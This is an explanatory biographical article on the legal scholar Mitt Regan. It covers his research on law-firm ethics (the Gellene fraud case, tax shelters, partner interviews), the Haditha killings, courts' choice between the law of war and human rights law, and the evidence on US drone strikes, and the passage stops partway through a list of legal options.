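# Mitt Regan: from legal ethics to drone strikes and military AI

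## Legal training, Georgetown and the study of lawyers

Milton C. "Mitt" Regan Jr. (born 1952) is an American legal scholar. He is McDevitt Professor of Jurisprudence at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, DC, and directs its Center on Ethics and the Legal Profession. For more than twenty years he wrote about families and then about lawyers, especially those in large corporate firms. He later turned to military ethics. He held a chair at the US Naval Academy in 2015–16, published a book on drone strikes in 2022 and since about then has written papers on weapons that use AI. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, where he is a research associate, now lists the law and ethics of military AI first among his fields. He brings to the subject a legal ethicist's interest in how workplaces shape conduct. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, the Naval Academy's ethics centre, says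 his work covers the organisational, cultural and psychological sides of ethical problems in business, law practice and the military.

Legal ethics is the set of rules and principles for how lawyers should behave towards clients, courts and everyone else. Some of it is binding, and a lawyer who hides a conflict of interest, for example, can lose the licence to practise. The rest is debate about what a good lawyer owes to people other than the client. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how force may be used in war. Writers on the ethics of war separate *jus ad bellum*, which concerns when a state may resort to force, from *jus in bello*, which concerns how it may use force once a war is under way. The law of armed conflict belongs to *jus in bello* and binds both sides, whether or not they were right to fight. Its rule of distinction requires attackers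 to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target or giving a warning.

Regan came to law from public policy. His curriculum vitae (Regan, 2021) lists a BA in political science from the University of Houston (1976), a master's degree in urban planning and public policy from the University of California, Los Angeles (1978) and a law degree from Georgetown (1985). In between, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Regan, Milton C., Jr*, he worked as a policy analyst in Alexandria, Virginia, and as an economist for a public employees' union. After law school he clerked for two judges, which in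 the United States means spending a year or so doing research and drafting for each. He clerked for Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then on the federal appeals court in Washington (1985–86), and Justice William J. Brennan Jr. of the Supreme Court (1986–87). From August 1987 to November 1990 he was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, in the Washington office of Davis Polk & Wardwell, a Wall Street firm. He joined the Georgetown faculty in 1991, became a full professor in 1994 and held the McDevitt chair by 2018.

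His first two books were about the family. In an earlier CV, Regan (2018) lists *Family Law and the Pursuit of Intimacy* (1993) and *Alone Together: Law and the Meanings of Marriage* (1999), and groups his articles of the 1990s under political philosophy, theories of identity and family law. His articles on law firms start in 1998, so the two subjects overlapped for a while. Regan gives no reason for the change in either CV, so any link to his three years at Davis Polk is a guess.

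### The fall of John Gellene

*Eat What You Kill* (2004) is about a lawyer who went to prison. The title is law-firm slang for paying partners according to the business they bring in, rather than by seniority as older firms had done. Georgetown Law's current faculty profile of Regan credits Tanina Rostain as co-author, but this appears to be a mistake, because the publisher's page and both CVs name Regan alone.

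The lawyer was John Gellene, a bankruptcy partner at the New York firm Milbank, Tweed, Hadley & McCloy. Judge Ripple (1999) set out the facts in the federal appeals case, *USA. v. Gellene*. In 1993 Lawrence Lederman, the head of Milbank's mergers and acquisitions department, brought Gellene in to restructure Bucyrus-Erie, a Wisconsin maker of mining equipment with more than $200 million of debt. The company filed for bankruptcy in February 1994. Its lawyers had to disclose under oath "any connection" with the company, its creditors or other interested parties, so that the court could judge whether their loyalties were divided. Gellene named Goldman Sachs, the largest shareholder, and Jackson National Life, the largest creditor. He left out South Street Funds, which held about $35 million in secured notes and leasehold interests, and Mikael Salovaara, one of the two financiers behind it. Milbank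 was working for both at the time. When the court asked for a fuller statement, Gellene omitted both again.

Toni Lichstein, a Milbank partner who worked on the same matters, raised the possible conflict in December 1993, and Gellene and Lederman both told her there was none. She raised it again in March 1994, and Gellene gave her much the same answer. The court awarded Milbank about $1.8 million in fees. In late 1996 Jackson National found out about the work for Salovaara and asked the court to take the fees back. Gellene then lied to his partners about the deadline for a reply and altered a document to hide its date. In March 1998 a jury convicted him of two counts of bankruptcy fraud and one of perjury, and he received a 15-month sentence.

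Regan does not excuse any of this, but he thinks bad character explains too little of it. An unsigned lecture outline, U.S. Courts' *U.S. V. Gellene*, collects the key passages. Regan sees Gellene's flaw as a habit of lying to escape the results of his own carelessness. He thinks Gellene's personality was otherwise not very different from other lawyers', and may even have helped him in a competitive practice. Regan therefore looks to the culture of the large firm, especially the "tournament" among partners, specialised practice groups, and the teams that firms assemble for high-stakes work.

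In the opening chapter of *Eat What You Kill*, Regan (2004) traces the history of the tournament. Early in the twentieth century Paul Cravath built a New York firm that hired new graduates, trained them and promoted very few. Between 1906 and 1948, 44 of its 462 associates became partners, and the rest had to leave. Other Wall Street firms copied the model, and for decades the major firms had an unspoken understanding that they would not compete for each other's clients or lawyers. By the 1990s that understanding had ended, and lawyers had to keep competing after they made partner. Milbank had lured Lederman from another firm in late 1991 to make Milbank more aggressive, and he had become its highest-paid partner, at $1.25 million a year.

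Gellene did specialised work that someone else had to bring in. W. Bradley Wendel, a legal ethicist at Cornell, returns to this part of the book in *Rumors of the Death of BigLaw Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a review of Regan's later work. He describes a bankruptcy partner who depended almost entirely on a powerful corporate partner for work and could not realistically refuse to cooperate. For someone in that position, full disclosure put future work at risk as well as one fee.

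It is unclear how much a single case can show, but two facts in this one point to Gellene's character as an explanation for his conduct. Lichstein worked at the same firm, on the same matters and with the same senior partner, and she asked the awkward question twice. The jury also heard that Gellene had falsely claimed to be a member of the New York bar, a lie unrelated to Bucyrus.

Sather (2006), a bankruptcy lawyer who heard Regan speak at a Texas bar meeting, found the book a difficult read, though good on the pressure to cut corners. In *The Sad Case of John Gellene*, he attributed much of the outcome to bad luck. The government official overseeing the bankruptcy was a former chief federal prosecutor, and so more likely than most to see a crime. Gellene's own successful plan had also given control of Bucyrus to Jackson National, the creditor with the strongest motive to investigate. In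 another case of the period, the firm Weil Gotshal also failed seriously in its duty to disclose, but it gave up $1 million in fees and kept its client. These points help explain why Gellene went to prison, but Regan was explaining why he kept quiet. If anything, the Weil Gotshal case supports Regan, since a lawyer who expects to lose some fees at worst has less reason to speak up.

### Tax shelters

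Regan's next cases involved whole firms. In a 2010 chapter, "Taxes and Death", he told the story of Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Texas firm that wanted to grow but did not earn enough per partner to attract the best recruits from elsewhere. In 1998 Jenkens took on Paul Daugerdas, a lawyer and accountant with a practice in tax shelters, arrangements for reducing a client's tax. Daugerdas promised $6 million of business a year and wanted pay based on his own revenue. Lawyers at the firm argued at length about him and about whether the work was legitimate. He brought in $28 million in the first year, and Jenkens rose from 77th to 57th in the *American Lawyer* ranking of the top 100 firms. The tax authorities caught up with the firm within a few years. Jenkens shrank from 600 lawyers in 2001 to 144 in 2006, admitted marketing fraudulent shelters, paid a $76 million penalty and closed in 2007. John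 Flood summarised and criticised the chapter in the online review journal Jotwell in 2011.

Regan argues that a firm's hold on its market is weak because lawyers can leave and take clients with them. He also argues that practice groups inside the firm drift apart, and that managers have to persuade the highest earners to stay. Daugerdas was in effect a solo practitioner in a distant office that management did not control. In a Jotwell review, Flood wrote that Regan's account omitted the role of regulation in lawyers' ethics and the rise of large professional service firms run by committees and risk managers. Flood saw Jenkens as the last of an older kind of firm, which would make it a poor guide to the newer ones.

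The book that followed partly answers the first complaint, whether or not Regan intended it to. *Confidence Games* (Rostain and Regan, 2014) puts the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, near the centre of the story. Anti-tax politicians were attacking the agency just as competition among professional firms grew fiercer. Tax advisers relaxed their norms against aggressive advice, and new financial instruments made it harder to detect abusive shelters, which claim tax benefits the law does not recognise. The shelters had names like BOSS, BLIPS and COBRA, and some came from respected accounting firms such as KPMG and Ernst & Young. Rostain and Regan put the fees in the hundreds of millions of dollars and the loss to the Treasury in the billions. They also argue that the firms defrauded their own clients. *Snake Hall*, a guest post in the British trade magazine Legal Business,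 highlights this argument and the pressure to raise profit per partner. By 2004 civil penalties and prosecutions had ended the boom in shelters.

The second complaint looks weaker in light of the book. KPMG was the kind of large, managed organisation that Flood expected to replace firms like Jenkens, and it also sold tax shelters.

### What partners say about their work

Scandals are a poor guide to ordinary legal practice. Regan and Lisa Rohrer, a senior fellow at the Georgetown ethics center, interviewed partners in large US firms to find out whether business concerns are crowding out professional values, as many critics of the profession believe. Their book *BigLaw* (2021) draws on interviews from 2009 to 2016, 279 of them by Wendel's account.

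Regan and Rohrer describe the firm's problem with two ideas from game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off if everyone does so. A partner can gain by hoarding clients and not mentoring junior lawyers, but a firm full of such partners suffers. In an Assurance Game, people are willing to cooperate, but only if they trust that others will too. Managers therefore have to reward cooperation and also convince partners that their colleagues will cooperate. Money accomplishes part of this, and the rest comes from rewards in the work itself, such as solving a client's problem or helping a colleague, which a partner may not find at another firm. They argue that business and professional values can support each other when managers get this right.

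The obstacle is a market inside the firm that, as far as Wendel knows, scholars had not described before. When a partner brings in a client or new work, the firm records an "origination credit", which counts heavily toward the partner's pay. A corporate partner who needs tax and litigation specialists to win a client can offer them a share of the credit, which ties the team together. But firms barely regulate these bargains (one interviewee called the market "the Wild, Wild West"), and a "rainmaker", a partner who brings in a lot of business, can keep the credit and leave the specialists with little recourse. Managers hesitate to step in because the rainmaker can leave and take the clients. The same imbalance existed between Gellene and Lederman, but here it is a routine feature of large firms.

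Clients unintentionally make this worse because they find legal advice hard to judge and treat profits per partner as a sign of quality. Firms then raise that number by dropping less profitable partners, keeping more partners on lower tiers and hiring rainmakers from rivals, all of which makes origination matter more. Regan and Rohrer also think origination credit is the main reason women partners earn less than men. Wendel cites a 2020 survey that put average pay at $1.13 million for male equity partners and $784,000 for women, with average originations of $3.1 million and $2.1 million.

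The answer to the main question is fairly hopeful. Partners said they advised clients on the spirit of the law as well as its letter, and would tell a client when a plan was legal but wrong. The authors say this "suggests, although it certainly does not prove", that a fuller sense of duty has survived. That caution is needed because partners have every reason to describe themselves as wise counsellors, and an interview cannot show what they did when a large client pushed back. The Gellene book, by contrast, had sworn evidence about conduct but covered only one lawyer.

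Wendel's review in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* is mostly favourable. Regan is a faculty adviser to the journal, and Wendel has a stake in the argument because the book criticises his own theory of legal ethics. His most serious complaint is that the partners come across as complacent about the status quo and ready to overlook injustices that no clear rule forbids. Regan and Rohrer provide some of the evidence for this. They warn that lawyers who identify with a client tend to treat harm to others as a liability risk, and so disregard people too weak to sue. They add that the law constrains lawyers only weakly when they interpret it themselves, which was the problem with the tax shelters. Wendel also finds little in the interviews about padded bills, though pressure to bill hours is a known cause of fraud, and little in the book about work-life balance. He writes that lawyers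 of colour presumably face the same problem with credit as women do, but that Regan and Rohrer do not explore it.

### Current work on the profession

Regan has continued this work alongside his military research. Georgetown Law's Center on Ethics and the Legal Profession lists four programmes, on technology, international security, democracy, and business and human rights. The center runs an annual workshop for law firms' general counsel, the lawyers who advise a firm on its duties and risks. Regan, Thomas Morgan and John Dzienkowski co-author the casebook *Professional Responsibility: Problems and Materials*, which reached its 15th edition in 2026.

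He also sits on the board of Lawyers Defending American Democracy, which Georgetown Law describes as non-partisan. He helps coordinate its amicus briefs, the written arguments that outsiders to a case submit to a court.

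## Military ethics and national security posts from 2015

Regan spent the academic year 2015–16 at the US Naval Academy as Distinguished Chair in Ethics at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. He was already speaking on national security by then. The earliest such talk in his 2018 CV, from October 2013, was on leadership and cognitive biases at a symposium on teaching national security law. In April 2015 he gave a paper on just war theory at the Stockdale Center, and in June he spoke in Canberra on whether US targeted killings were executions or lawful combat. The Stockdale Center also lists him as an adjunct at the Australian National University's Centre for Military and Security Law, a post he already held during his year as chair. He then stayed on at the Stockdale Center as a senior fellow, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo still gives him that title in a biography from 2024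 or later.

Regan does not explain in either of his CVs why he moved from studying law firms to studying war. In a lecture at the University of Oxford, he mentioned only that he had focused on military ethics "in recent years". In a 2022 CBS News interview, *Ethics and impact of drone strikes*, he said he wrote his drone book because both sides of the debate made factual claims without evidence, which explains the book but not his change of field.

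Regan's CV shows that he worked on moral psychology before he turned to military ethics. In 2007 he published an article on moral intuitions and organisational culture and gave a talk to lawyers called "Are They Just Bad Apples?", and in 2010 he organised a panel on neuroscience and moral reasoning. There may also have been a personal link. His Georgetown colleague David Luban held a chair at the Stockdale Center from 2013 to 2015, according to the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *Biographies 2025* (2025), though nothing there connects the two appointments.

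### One minute in Haditha

In November 2005 a bomb exploded under a US Marine vehicle in Haditha, Iraq, killing one Marine and seriously wounding another. Sergeant Frank Wuterich, who led the convoy, pulled over and saw five young men standing by a white car, ten or fifteen metres away. They had no weapons and made no move towards him. He knelt in the road and shot all five, less than a minute after the blast. The men were four students and the driver they had hired to take them to class. Marines killed 24 Iraqis in Haditha that day, most of them later, in their homes, but Regan's argument concerns only the first five.

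He developed it with Kevin Mullaney, a naval officer and organisational psychologist at the Naval Academy, in *One Minute in Haditha* (2019), and set it out at length in the Oxford lecture. The rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, which meant the person had shown hostile action or intent. Regan wanted to know how Wuterich could have thought these men met the test.

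One answer is that anger and fear overwhelmed his reason. Regan accepts this as part of the explanation, but thinks Wuterich also lacked an emotion he should have had, a visceral aversion to killing innocent people. Regan contrasts him with Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who intervened in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Thompson's fury alerted him to the wrong and moved him to act. He ordered his crew to fire on any US soldiers who tried to stop him rescuing the villagers.

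The idea that emotion can guide moral judgement draws on research into the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in emotion and decisions. People with damage there can usually still reason in the abstract, but they make very bad practical choices. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio attributes this to the loss of feelings that normally guide decisions. A person weighing an option usually has a feeling about how it would turn out, which pushes them towards or away from it before they are aware of having judged it. Experience corrects these feelings. A child who hits another and hears "How would you like it?" comes to associate hitting with distress, and in time the distress comes before the blow and prevents it. Regan agrees with the philosopher James Woodward that a sharp line between emotion and reason is misleading, because this process involves so much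 learning and calculation. He calls the step from practical choices to moral ones "more speculative".

Regan then compares the minute before the blast with the minute after. Before the blast, Wuterich was watching for bombs and ambushes, and had changed the usual route back to base. He had a duty to bring his squad home and not to harm local people who posed no threat. Regan thinks that if Wuterich had seen five unarmed men by a car then, he would probably have looked more closely before acting.

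After the blast, Wuterich interpreted everything as part of an attack. Marines rehearsed their response to a roadside bomb at every briefing so that they could "react without thinking". They were to get out of the kill zone, cordon off the area and look for the man who set off the bomb. "My training would take over from here," Wuterich recalled. He thought the car might be a car bomb and saw the students as "military age males". A colleague shouted at them in broken Arabic to get down. By Wuterich's account, they started to run, which convinced him that they were part of the attack.

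Regan doubts that deliberate reasoning alone could have interrupted this sequence. A strong enough aversion to killing civilians might have slowed Wuterich down, and even a short delay would have given him time to learn more. The men were standing by the road because someone in the convoy had waved their car over. The Iraqi soldiers travelling with the Marines could have spoken to them. Anyone who had just set off a bomb would probably have been moving away from the convoy.

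Wuterich already knew the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement, so more instruction in the rules would not have helped much. Regan suggests that training could strengthen two kinds of aversion. Outcome aversion is distress at what happens to the victim, and it depends on empathy. Troops feel little empathy for local people they suspect of helping the enemy, so unit leaders could teach them about the dangers civilians face from all sides. Action aversion is distress at performing the act oneself. It can arise even when no one will be hurt, for example at the prospect of firing a toy gun at someone. To strengthen action aversion, Regan would appeal to professional identity, so that a Marine feels that protecting innocent people is part of the job. He compares this to Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice, until the right response becomes a habit.

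Regan and Mullaney returned to that idea in "Emotion, Ethics, and Military Virtues", which the *Journal of Military Ethics* published in February 2024. Besides Aristotle, they cite studies of role-play for nursing students, research on moral choices in video games and an assessment of ethics training for soldiers on deployment, which give some idea of what such practice might involve. Todd and Tripodi similarly argue in *Behavioral Ethics* that military ethics courses should cover intuitive decisions and the pressure of situations, and that this works best when students learn by experience. Regan told his Oxford audience that he was near the start of the project, and he offered no evidence that training of this kind changes when soldiers fire.

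According to the abstract of the lecture, the University of Oxford's *One Minute in Haditha*, people can be responsible for the emotions they habitually feel in a given situation, as well as for failing to control them. So even if drill and brain processes had determined how Wuterich saw the scene before he could think, he still failed morally, though part of the failure came before the blast, in what he had not learned to feel. The argument is convincing for habits a person had a fair chance to form, but Wuterich was on his first combat deployment and the Marine Corps had chosen what he rehearsed, so some of the blame must also fall on those who trained him. Regan had treated John Gellene similarly, using the culture of the law firm to explain a lie without excusing it.

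The evidence is a more serious problem, because the reconstruction relies heavily on Wuterich's own later account, and he had good reason to describe shooting five unarmed people as a trained reflex. Regan also has no separate measure of how much aversion Wuterich felt, and infers that it was too weak from the fact that he fired. Thompson is an imperfect comparison too because, unlike Wuterich, he had not just lost a man to a bomb.

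The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale and Matthew Talbert offer a rival explanation, arguing that perpetrators' beliefs, goals and values often explain war crimes. The phrase "military age males" fits that view at least as well. A Marine who believed that any young man near a bomb was probably an enemy could have fired without any lapse of feeling, and in that case training should address that belief first.

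### War, policing and the courts

Wuterich's rules required him to judge individuals, and in a later essay Regan considers when the law should require this of soldiers. Human rights law, which governs policing, lets the state take a life only when nothing else will stop a grave threat. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy fighters who pose no threat at that moment, and it tolerates some civilian deaths. Governments fighting rebels at home often deny that there is an armed conflict, partly because admitting it would suggest that they have lost control. Britain denied it throughout the thirty years of the Troubles in Northern Ireland. Courts usually accept the government's denial and so judge the fighting by human rights law alone.

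Some lawyers welcome this because human rights law is stricter. Regan (2024) argues in *International Law and the Humanization of Warfare* that it will weaken human rights law in the long run. He says courts should decide for themselves whether an armed conflict exists and, if it does, apply both human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

His main example is *Kerimova v. Russia*, a case from the Chechen wars. Some 1,500 rebels had fortified Urus-Martan, a town of about 35,000 people, and Russian air strikes killed fourteen residents. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia had "no choice" but to bomb. It ruled against Russia because the military had not warned or evacuated the residents and had used indiscriminate bombs in a populated area. Regan notes that the court never asked which rebels were threatening whom, as it would after a police shooting. It also implied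 that a better-planned bombing could lawfully have killed bystanders. He fears that if "absolutely necessary" can stretch that far, it will protect people less from the police in peacetime.

He prefers the approach of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in a case from Argentina. About forty guerrillas broke into a barracks and fought the army for thirty hours, and 29 of them died. Argentina called it a criminal rebellion, but the commission found that it was an armed conflict and that the attackers were lawful targets.

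Regan also borrows an argument from Janina Dill, who studies law and morality in war at Oxford. She argues that soldiers in danger tend to see threats in ways that favour themselves and their comrades, so a rule that depends on their judging each person separately may protect fewer people than it is meant to. The minute in Haditha is a fair example of this.

An obvious objection is that a court would give a state more freedom to kill than the state had claimed. Regan replies that states avoid the label for political reasons, and that by this stage they are already using military weapons. *Kerimova* is a difficult case for his argument because Russia lost under human rights law. He says the court could have reached the same result through the duty of precaution in the law of armed conflict. He may well be right, but if so, the choice of law made little difference to the people of Urus-Martan.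 The harm he predicts would appear in ordinary policing, and the essay gives no example of it.

Regan's distrust of official labels also bears on American politics. Just Security's *The Supreme Court*, an article from autumn 2025 that appears on Regan's author page at the site, attacks President Trump's attempt to send National Guard troops to Chicago over the governor's objections. The government had told the Supreme Court that judges should not second-guess the president about an emergency. The article argues that courts defer to presidents over foreign wars, but that troops on American streets threaten rights judges have to protect, and that the Constitution divides military power among the branches of government and the states. Its tone is far sharper than that of Regan's academic work, and it includes a comparison to the German army's oath to Hitler in 1934. On 23 December the court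 ruled against Trump by six votes to three, as Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reports. The ruling rested on the narrower ground that the president probably lacked authority under the statute in question.

### The Center on National Security

Regan was co-director of Georgetown's Center on National Security for several years. A biography from 2015–16 does not mention the post, but his August 2018 CV and the author's note to the February 2024 paper do. He no longer appears to hold it. A Georgetown Law list of the center's faculty, from 2025 or later, describes him only as a professor and names other people as directors and assistant directors. His current faculty profile, which includes a 2026 casebook edition, also omits the title. He now coordinates a Georgetown programme on law, ethics and international security.

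The biographies do not describe Regan's duties as co-director. According to his CV, he has taught national security courses and run workshops on new books, including one in 2017 on Kenneth Watkin's study of the boundary between war and policing. Others led most of the research projects, but Regan was principal investigator on "Split-Second Ethics", a study of neuroscience and rapid decisions in combat funded by a Georgetown University grant. He was also a senior researcher on a European project about counterterrorism, and he takes part in a project on AI-enabled weapons.

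Regan was also an adviser on Ukraine. In May 2022 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom set up the Atrocity Crimes Advisory Group to help Ukrainian prosecutors with war crimes cases. Clint Williamson, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, and Anna Cave, the center's executive director, led Georgetown's part in it, and Georgetown Law named Regan as one of several faculty advisers. Georgetown Law (2023) reported State Department support of $20 million over two years. Its later account, *Justice for Ukraine*, gives an initial $10 million and a further $8.5 million to last until late 2025. According to his profile, Regan helped the group develop cases for prosecution, but the profile does not identify them.

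The project on cumulative civilian harm, under way since 2023, is closer to his own research. Proportionality applies to one attack at a time, so a thousand attacks can each be lawful even if the total harm is enormous. The law also doesn't count the slower damage of a long war, such as failing water and power supplies. The University of Essex leads the project, working with Georgetown, Oxford, Duke and the Israel Democracy Institute. The British funding is £1.5 million, according to the University of Oxford. Georgetown Law's *What We Do* says the researchers are interviewing senior military and political figures in the United States, Britain and Israel about whether they consider cumulative harm, and building a database of what states do.

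They hope to add a standard of "strategic proportionality" to the existing rule. According to the American grant abstract, which Trea reproduces, a government would have to weigh the total harm to civilians against its "clearly defined strategic objectives". This would fill a gap, but much depends on who defines the objectives. A government that aimed to destroy an armed group completely could claim that almost any amount of civilian harm was worth it. Regan knows that the existing test is hard to define. His 2018 CV lists a paper in progress on proportionality as an "essentially contested concept", meaning one whose proper use people will go on disputing.

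## The study of drone strikes, 2022 to 2023

Judging whether an attack is proportionate requires estimating what it will achieve and how many civilians it will harm. In *Drone Strike* (2022), Regan reviews the evidence on both for two decades of American targeted killing, meaning planned lethal strikes on chosen individuals, mostly by drones. He covers only strikes outside war zones, most of them in north-west Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* (2023), he estimates that the United States carried out between 900 and 1,100 such strikes from 2002 to 2021, killing at least 4,000 people. The numbers are rough, partly because the government does not always acknowledge a strike.

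The book reviews other people's research. Regan read more than 60 empirical studies, as well as captured Al Qaeda letters that the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point keeps online. He starts with Israel's killings of Palestinian militants during the Second Intifada, the uprising of the early 2000s, and research on what happens to armed groups that lose their leaders. He then turns to the American strikes on Al Qaeda and finally to their effects on civilians.

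### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

Comparing figures on drone strikes and terrorist attacks can mislead, because the United States sends drones where it thinks a group is most dangerous. The areas with the most strikes will therefore often have the most attacks too, even if each strike prevents some. Researchers call this endogeneity. A randomised trial would avoid it, but nobody can choose missile targets at random. In *Double Standards* (2021), Raman, Lushenko and Kreps cite endogeneity as a reason descriptive figures alone cannot show how a change in drone policy affected civilian deaths.

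In the same years, the United States also strengthened its defences against terrorism and shared more intelligence with allies, and either change could have prevented attacks without any drones. Even counting attacks involves judgement. Sterman (2023), in *Endless War Challenges Analysis of Drone Strike Effectiveness*, points out that as Al Qaeda's branches split up, analysts have to decide which attacks are Al Qaeda's. In Yemen, according to a scholar he quotes, some of the splinters are no more than mercenary gangs. Regan thinks newer studies handle cause and effect better than older ones, but warns that their findings still conflict in places.

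### What the strikes did to Al Qaeda

Whether the strikes worked depends on their aim, and if it was to destroy Al Qaeda, they failed. In *Drone Strikes and Evidence-Based Counterterrorism*, Regan (2022) reports that the group was larger than ever and that strikes had no discernible effect on its total number of attacks. Killing leaders works best early in a group's life, and Al Qaeda was fairly mature when strikes began in 2002. It had enough bureaucracy and routine to replace people it lost, and its local groups chose their own times and places to attack.

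Strikes had more effect locally. Most studies find that attacks, and deaths from them, fell for one to four weeks in the places where strikes took place. Attacks then returned to roughly their earlier level unless the strikes continued. In Pakistan, sustaining the effect required constant surveillance, persistent strikes and the cooperation of local partners. The research on revenge attacks is mixed. Some of it suggests that a group will bring forward an attack it had already planned, to show local people that it is still strong, which changes the timing of attacks but not the total number.

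The finding most favourable to the drone campaign concerns Al Qaeda Core, the top leadership around Osama bin Laden and the part of the network most committed to attacking the United States and the West. By Regan's count, it helped coordinate five major attacks on Western targets from 2002 to 2005. It also organised six plots that the authorities stopped between 2006 and 2013, including one to blow up six airliners over the Atlantic. From 2008 the United States stepped up its strikes on the tribal areas of Pakistan, where the Core was based. The Core lost experienced leaders, and the survivors had to travel and communicate less. Regan relies here on Loidolt's *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), which examines the captured letters and finds that the unit responsible for attacks abroad was affected first. Al Qaeda began moving people out in 2010, and in January 2011 bin Laden approved a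 complete evacuation.

Regan concludes that these strikes probably helped lower the risk of an attack in the United States, although he thinks stronger defences were the main reason it fell. The letters are good evidence that strikes hurt the leadership, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Zimmerman (2023), in *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones*, offers other explanations. Al Qaeda's regional branches already had many of the skills needed to attack abroad, and may have chosen to concentrate on local wars. The United States had also closed diplomatic posts and withdrawn people from dangerous areas, which left fewer Americans to attack. American commandos killed bin Laden in May 2011, and the effect of his death is hard to separate from that of the drones.

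Regan doubts that more strikes on the Core would reduce the risk much further, unless the group regains a safe haven in Afghanistan. Even then, drones would have to fly from more distant bases and rely on poorer intelligence, and would be more likely to kill civilians. He sees some promise in using strikes to persuade local groups to stick to local aims, and cites the al-Nusra Front's departure from Al Qaeda in Syria as an example. This would mean tolerating a low level of terrorism, which the political scientist Daniel Byman calls the "good enough doctrine".

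### Civilian deaths and the meaning of precision

Two organisations' counts show the civilian share of deaths falling sharply.

| Source of estimate | 2002–2012 | 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New America, a US think tank | 11.2% | 3.5% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a UK news organisation | 23.3% | 4.4% |

The two counts differ by a factor of two for the earlier period, so neither is exact. According to *Expanded Discussion of Drone Strike Databases from Chapter 3*, an appendix to a Cambridge University Press book, New America works from Pakistani and international news reports and looks for at least two reputable sources for each strike, so its figures can be no more accurate than those reports. But both counts contradict the claim that drones consistently killed more civilians than militants.

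Regan divides the period at 2013 because in May of that year President Obama announced a rule that officials had to be nearly certain no civilian would die in a strike outside areas of active hostilities. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps date the decline in civilian deaths to July 2011 and suggest that the rule was in force well before the announcement. Lushenko (2023), in *Drone Strike—Analyzing Public Perceptions of Legitimacy*, credits the rule with cutting civilian deaths in Pakistan from about thirteen a month to one or fewer.

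Even so, the United States did not meet its own standard. Regan's explanation is that precision depends on an organisation's procedures as well as its technology. A guided missile can hit the house its operators chose and still kill a family if they were wrong about who was inside. Following Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties, Regan says that armed forces need to collect accurate casualty figures, combine them to find the underlying causes, pass the lessons to everyone involved in strikes, and rewrite their guidance. The United States had not made this routine. For a long time it denied causing any civilian deaths, so it had no acknowledged mistakes to investigate. Its later figures were well below credible outside estimates. A similar concern comes up in the debate over AI targeting under the name "paradox of precision".

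The fall in civilian deaths supports Regan because it seems to have followed a change in the rules. Weapons also improved. Zimmerman describes the R9X, a missile with blades instead of explosives, which the United States used to kill the Al Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on a Kabul balcony in 2022 without harming bystanders. But the earliest known use of the R9X was in 2017, several years after the decline began.

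Deaths are only part of the harm drone strikes cause. In a poor area, one strike can destroy a house that several families share, or their means of earning a living. Some investigations also report distress from the constant presence of drones, which is hard to separate from the trauma of living among armed groups. Regan found no rigorous research on property damage and urgently called for some. Phone records can show that a strike disrupted people's lives, though not what they lost. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes a study of more than 12 billion phone records from Yemen, which found that civilians who lived through a nearby strike changed how they moved and communicated.

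Research consistently finds strong local opposition to drone strikes. The most rigorous studies do not support critics' frequent argument that this anger brings terrorist groups new recruits, and residents resent the militants as well. Regan also cites substantial research that finds no link between civilian casualties and later attacks. However, Blank (2023), in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing*, cites work on Afghanistan and Iraq by Luke Condra and colleagues, whose data are consistent with the claim that civilian casualties increased recruitment to insurgent groups. Those were large ground wars, so the result does not refute Regan's finding, but it is a reason not to apply that finding everywhere.

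### Armed conflict or self-defence

Since 2001 the United States has considered itself in an armed conflict with Al Qaeda, and therefore free to rely on the more permissive rules of war. In July 2022 Regan used his findings to question this position in *Drone Strikes, Military Advantage, and Armed Conflict*, an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point.

His argument starts from military advantage, which the proportionality test weighs against civilian harm. Killing a commander in a conventional army normally brings such an advantage, because orders and resources come from the top and the loss weakens everyone below. Al Qaeda is a network whose leaders give broad guidance, while local groups raise their own money, plan their own attacks and can often replace the people they lose. A strike may therefore kill a leader without bringing Al Qaeda's defeat any closer, and this seems to have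 happened for twenty years. If a strike brings no military advantage, it is not militarily necessary, and even one civilian death would be disproportionate.

The United States could instead define the advantage as a lower risk of attack at home. By that measure the strikes on Al Qaeda Core did bring an advantage, although Regan thinks they shifted terrorism to other parts of the world without reducing the total. But protecting the country from attack is the usual justification for self-defence, so he suggests treating each strike as a separate act of self-defence, permissible only against a serious threat. Obama's 2013 rules came close to this by requiring a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, but they were policy, not law.

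The inference from the strikes' effect on the network to a lack of military advantage is open to challenge. Lawyers usually consider the advantage expected from a particular attack, or the operation it belongs to, and do not require it to bring the end of the war nearer. Four weeks of reduced violence in one district could count, as could the death of a skilled bomb-maker. Regan accepts that strikes can temporarily weaken a local group. His evidence is strongest against the assumption that killing an Al Qaeda leader is always worthwhile, wherever the leader is.

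He also concedes a difficulty with his own proposal. Self-defence belongs to *jus ad bellum*, the rules on resorting to force, so another body of law has to govern the strike itself, and each candidate has problems:

- **The rules on resorting to force.** A state could apply these to each strike as well. But they exist to protect other states' sovereignty, and lawyers have always kept them separate from the rules on conduct.
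- **Human rights law.** This is the usual answer outside armed conflict. It focuses on immediate threats to individuals, however, and the United States denies that its obligations under the main treaty on civil and political rights apply abroad.
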